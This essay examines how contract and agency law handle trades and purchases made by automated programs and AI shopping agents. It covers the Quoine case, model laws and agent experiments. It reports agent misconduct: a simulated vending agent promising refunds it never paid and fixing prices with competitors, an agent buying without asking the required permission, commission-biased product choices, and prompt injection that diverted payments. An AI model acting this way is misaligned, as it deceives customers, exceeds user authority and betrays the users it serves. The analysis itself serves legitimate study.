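B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin in 13 trades. The buyers didn't have that much bitcoin, so their balances went negative. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made completed orders irreversible.

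Both trading programs had worked as their designers intended. A rule blocking any trade at more than twice the last price would have prevented all 13.

### What the programmer knew

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. A contract normally binds people who misjudge a deal, except when one side is wrong about a term and the other side knows it. If a shop accidentally lists a $1,000 camera for $10, a buyer who realises this can't insist on the price. In Singapore, the contract is void if the other side actually knew of the mistake. If the other side didn't know but should have, a court can cancel the contract, provided that side also behaved unconscionably.

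A mistake makes a contract void only if it concerns one of the contract's terms, not just the circumstances. In an English case from 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats from a farmer, believing they were old. That belief didn't release him from the contract, even if the farmer knew of it, unless the farmer also realised that the trainer thought the contract promised old oats.

Nobody at B2C2 knew about the 13 trades when they happened, so four of the five judges looked at what Boonen had known. His program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so its offers reflected choices he had already made. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until the trades took place.

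The judges decided that Boonen had no such knowledge or plan. He had chosen the fallback mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought trades at that price were unlikely, and he didn't know Quoine's program had failed. The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades. Quoine had therefore broken its contract by reversing the trades. If Boonen had learned of the shortage on 19 April and left his program running to profit from it, the result might have been different.

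Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances of the trades. Boonen himself emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote, and he did not think traders had agreed to accept whatever their computers did. He would have allowed the reversal because it harmed nobody who had since acquired the bitcoin.

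The majority's best argument is that people who trade through programs give up the chance to review each deal, so they need to know that completed trades will stand. This is persuasive when a price is 20% off, since a judge would struggle to tell a mistake from a bad bargain, but much less so at 250 times the market price. Mance's answer seems better for errors that large. An exchange can avoid the dispute by agreeing on a limit with its customers in advance. Quoine had posted a warning that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the warning was not part of its contract with B2C2.

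### When nobody foresaw the choice

A court could ask Boonen why he had chosen the number 10. When an AI agent makes an offer, one company has trained the language model, another may have added instructions, and a user has typed a request, but the model produces a price that none of them has considered.

Suppose a seller's AI agent receives an offer of $9,000 for a $900 laptop. It writes in its log that the buyer has probably typed an extra zero, then accepts. Under the majority's test, the seller might keep the money, because no person knew of the mistake or planned to exploit one. If a human sales assistant had written the same note, the buyer would have a strong case for cancelling the sale.

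A court could broaden the test to cover this case, but the broader test might cover too much. Every developer knows that buyers sometimes mistype prices and that agents sometimes accept them. If that general knowledge were enough to meet the test, sellers could hardly rely on any automated sale.

The majority's reasoning works when a person could foresee the kind of offer a program would make, but whether the program is deterministic is a poor guide to that. An engineer can set up a language model to give the same output for the same input, yet still be unable to predict that output without running it. A program that picks a random price between $9 and $11 isn't deterministic, but its owner knows what to expect.

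The trial judge in the Quoine case expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Mance's test is easier to apply to such a system because it doesn't depend on what anyone was thinking beforehand. But a court must still decide what a reasonable trader would have thought of the deal, which is harder for an unusual product with no market price.

### Who pays for 500 office chairs?

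Suppose the manager of a 20-person firm tells an AI agent to buy office chairs as cheaply as possible. A wholesaler sells single chairs for $120 each, or 500 for $45 each with no returns. The agent minimises the price per chair and orders 500 for $22,500, although 20 single chairs would have cost $2,400.

The firm would probably lose under the majority's approach in the Quoine case. The order was clearly for 500 chairs, and the firm was mistaken about how its agent would behave. The wholesaler also had an ordinary reason to offer chairs in bulk. Mance's test might not help either, because a reasonable wholesaler could see an order for 500 chairs as good news rather than an obvious error.

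American law is similar. Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Act, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviews what they do. In their comments, the drafters anticipated programs that learn from experience and left it to the courts to interpret the Act to cover them.

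Under Arizona's version of the Act (*44-7010. Effect of change or error*), an individual can escape the effect of an error they made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. This protects a person who types 500 instead of 5 on a website with no confirmation page, but not the firm, because its own agent chose the number.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, which countries can choose to enact. The text and guide published by UNCITRAL (2025) treat automated systems as tools with no will of their own. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a system's action is attributed to the person who used the system to perform it, even if the result was unexpected, so the 500-chair order counts as the firm's.

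An optional article bars the wholesaler from relying on the order if the firm could not reasonably have expected it and the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that the firm didn't expect it. If the firm had bought three or four chairs a year from this wholesaler for a decade, the wholesaler should have phoned to check an order for 500, but it would have had no reason to suspect the same order from a new customer.

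This rule suits AI agents better than a test of the programmer's knowledge, because it depends on what a party should have known. It still leaves some uncertainty about a case like Quoine, where the error was obvious the next morning but nobody was watching when the trades happened. The drafters considered adding a rule on how to determine a party's state of mind when a machine acts, but left that to the courts.

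The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, has worked on both consumer and business contracts. On 15 April 2025 it adopted model rules for consumers' digital assistants (European Law Institute, *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). The rules cover both the purchases an assistant makes and the contract under which a company supplies it. They wouldn't apply to the firm, because it isn't a consumer.

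For businesses, the institute is drafting contract terms with UNCITRAL. A working draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome", and the choice between them would matter a great deal to the firm. The institute hasn't yet approved the draft.

| An outcome is unexpected if it... | Are the 500 chairs unexpected? |
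|---|---|
| Falls outside the limits or purposes in the contract | Yes, if the contract caps orders at, say, 50 chairs |
| Was not reasonable for the parties to expect | Probably, if the wholesaler knows the firm is small |
| Deviates from the limits or objectives the user set | Probably not, since the manager set no limit and asked for cheap chairs |

The last definition works for a competence failure, such as an agent ordering 500 chairs after its user capped the order at 20. It fails when the objective is misspecified, because the agent has done what the user literally asked.

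The draft also gives businesses four ways to handle an unexpected outcome. They can agree that the user isn't bound, that the user may object and ask to be released, that the user must give prompt notice to keep the order, or that the user must give prompt notice to reject it. Under the last and strictest option, a user who doesn't give prompt notice remains bound. That seems fair to the wholesaler, who needs to know whether to send the goods.

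All these rules divide the loss between buyer and seller. Under the Model Law, other laws govern any claim against the company that supplied the agent. Yet that company may be best placed to prevent another such order, for example by making its agent check the quantity first.

### Agents that shop and negotiate

Experiments since 2025 suggest that mistakes like the chair order are plausible. In Project Vend, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office shop for about a month in spring 2025. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites reports that people persuaded Claude to sell items at a loss and that it stocked up on tungsten cubes. Claude also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too eager to please customers.

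*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, tested AI buyers and sellers in price negotiations over 100 real products. Each buyer had a budget, and each seller was given the product's cost. Stronger models generally got better deals. Some buyers agreed to prices above their budgets, and some paid more than the retail price when their budgets allowed it. An agent may treat its budget as the amount it should spend rather than as a limit.

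In Anthropic's Project Deal, Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, each with $100 to spend, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. To compare models, Anthropic gave some people a stronger model and others a weaker one in parallel runs. The stronger model got prices two or three dollars better per item, on an average price of about $20. People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice they were doing worse.

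The participants were colleagues trading small items, so the figures are weak evidence about buying a house or a car. But the failure to notice is worrying, because people can't correct a disadvantage they don't know about. Better models won't necessarily remove that disadvantage, since the gap can remain if every agent improves but some people can afford stronger ones than others.

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) simulated a market with 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI agents. The customers' agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, so a quick reply was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as better quality. Suppose three caterers offer the same meal for $20, $25 and $30, and their offers arrive in random order. An agent that compares them pays $20, while one that takes the first pays $25 on average. The caterers then have more reason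 to reply quickly than to cut their prices.

The Microsoft researchers also let some businesses cheat with fake credentials, invented reviews, or hidden instructions to the customer's agent (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all three. With GPT-4o and some smaller models, prompt injection diverted every payment to the cheating businesses. These models are now old, but the contrast between them shows that developers can make agents much harder to manipulate.

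Sellers can also influence an agent without lying. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The agents' choices depended partly on where a product appeared on the page. Small changes to a product's description, written to appeal to AI buyers, could substantially increase its sales. Shoppers may therefore pay for products that their agents chose for the wording of the description rather than for quality.

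### Whose interests does the agent serve?

An agent can buy competently and still not buy what is best for its user. Desai and Riedl give the example of a user who asks for a record player under $450. The agent buys one for $350, although another seller offers the same one for $300. The agent may have chosen the more expensive seller because that seller opposes animal cruelty, which matches values the developer trained into the AI model. Or the company running the agent may earn a commission on the more expensive sale.

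In either case the user gets a suitable record player within budget and has no obvious reason to complain. Desai and Riedl cite a report that Daydream, an AI shopping service, already receives such a commission, equal to 20% of the sales it brings in.

Suppose an agent chooses the product with the highest score:

score = −price + w × commission

At a 20% commission, the $350 record player earns the platform $70. If the seller of the $300 one pays no commission, the agent chooses the more expensive one whenever w is above about 0.71. If the more expensive one cost only $310, the commission would be $62 and a w of 0.17 would be enough. Even a slight bias towards commissions can therefore decide many close choices, where the user is least likely to notice it.

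Agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others, has dealt with this problem for centuries. A human agent owes a duty of loyalty to the principal, the person the agent acts for. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who is sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and finds them for $9,000. The agent may not charge the principal $10,000 and keep the difference.

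Developers commonly train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai argue that a shopping agent also needs to be loyal to its user and disclose whom it acts for. They point to OpenAI's February 2025 guidelines, since revised, which ranked instructions from the platform and developer above those from the user. This ranking helps stop users from misusing a model, but it could also let a company secretly instruct a shopping agent to favour certain sellers.

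Agency law also helps with vague instructions. A human agent has implied authority to do what they reasonably understand the task to require. An office assistant told to buy cheap chairs would understand that the firm needs about 20. An agent who exceeds their authority can be liable for the difference. If someone authorises $100 for a delivery and the agent spends $150, the agent may owe $50. By the same reasoning, an assistant who bought 500 chairs might owe the firm up to $20,100.

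Such liability, like fines and shame, doesn't deter software. Desai and Riedl accept this, and they don't want courts to treat AI agents as people, partly because companies might then blame their software for their own failures. They use agency law to list harms that engineers should prevent. This is a sensible use of it, but engineers must still program standards such as "reasonably understands", which is no easier to program than "drive considerately".

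An agent's loyalty can also hurt the other people it deals with. In a simulation by the company Andon Labs in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending-machine business with instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It promised refunds that it never paid and coordinated prices with competitors. This served the business's stated goal well but treated customers badly. Riedl and Desai would limit loyalty to what the law allows, but much underhanded dealing is legal, so a loyal agent still needs to be honest with the other side.

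A strict duty of loyalty may also be wrong for some agents. Shoppers don't expect an assistant in a shoe shop to recommend the shop across the road, and an agent on a retailer's own website is in much the same position. The problem arises when a company presents its sales agent as the shopper's representative. Disclosure would solve much of this. Users can object if they are told that the agent chose a seller because it pays the company a commission, and they may be happy to pay the extra $50 if they are told that the choice was based on concerns about animal cruelty.

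A company may hide the commissions it takes from sellers, but an auditor could test its agent for bias by showing it thousands of pairs of identical products at the same price and varying which seller pays. A loyal agent would choose each product about half the time, regardless of which seller paid. Desai and Riedl think the requirement to avoid conflicts of interest is clear enough that companies can design agents to meet it and prove that they have.

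### Asking before buying

Desai and Riedl also suggest that agents explain an action before taking it. "I am about to buy 500 chairs for $22,500, with no returns" would have saved the firm. But an agent that explains every purchase isn't much of a help, and its user may soon approve by reflex. A rough rule is to ask when

chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of interrupting the user

If an agent has a 5% chance of misunderstanding an order and a mistake would waste $20,000, the expected loss is $1,000, which easily justifies a minute of the manager's time. For a $6 box of pens, the expected loss is at most 30 cents, so the agent should buy them without asking. If the wholesaler accepted returns, a mistake would cost only what it takes to ship the chairs back.

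This rule is weak because the agent has to estimate its own chance of error. An agent that is confident it should minimise the price per chair will not ask. For large orders, fixed rules are safer, such as requiring the agent to ask before any purchase that costs more than $500 or can't be returned.

Even a fixed rule can fail to stop an agent from acting without permission. OpenAI designed Operator, an agent it released in January 2025, to ask permission before any significant or irreversible action. But a Washington Post reporter found that it had bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery and fees, without consulting him. A notification from his credit card company gave him a chance to cancel or dispute the charge.

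Riedl and Desai see such payment systems as a second line of defence. Banks can refuse a purchase above the user's credit limit and can often reverse one that the agent had no authority to make. These safeguards don't protect users from an agent that spends their available money on things they don't want. The wholesaler could also fairly object to a reversal, because it delivered what the agent ordered.

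### Court decisions and current shopping agents

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a customer a lower fare. In 2024 the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable. Some businesses accept such losses voluntarily. Desai and Riedl cite an entrepreneur who honoured the wrong prices that the company's customer-service software had quoted.

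In March 2026 a US federal judge ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop its Comet browser from shopping on Amazon for users. The users had given permission, but Amazon had not, and Perplexity had concealed that an AI agent was acting. The judge based the preliminary order on a law against computer fraud, so it didn't settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. Perplexity appealed, and a higher court temporarily paused the order.

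Desai and Riedl conclude from the case that businesses will want to know when they are dealing with an AI agent. That is reasonable, since an error-prone agent may cause more returns. But Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. If a shop can exclude every agent except its own, its customers can't use one that puts their interests first.

Retailers and platforms already differ in how much they let an agent do unaided. In November 2025 Amazon began letting its assistant, Rufus, buy a chosen product automatically once the price fell to a level the customer had set. The customer then has 24 hours to cancel. Google introduced a similar service that month, but its agent asks the shopper to confirm before it buys. Both services leave little room for misunderstanding, because the shopper chooses the product and the price beforehand.

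General-purpose agents that work through a browser can also choose the product, the seller and the quantity, so anything the user forgot to mention matters more. A spending limit still helps. If the manager had given the agent a payment card with a $3,000 limit, the bank would have declined the payment for 500 chairs, and the firm could still have bought the 20 it needed.
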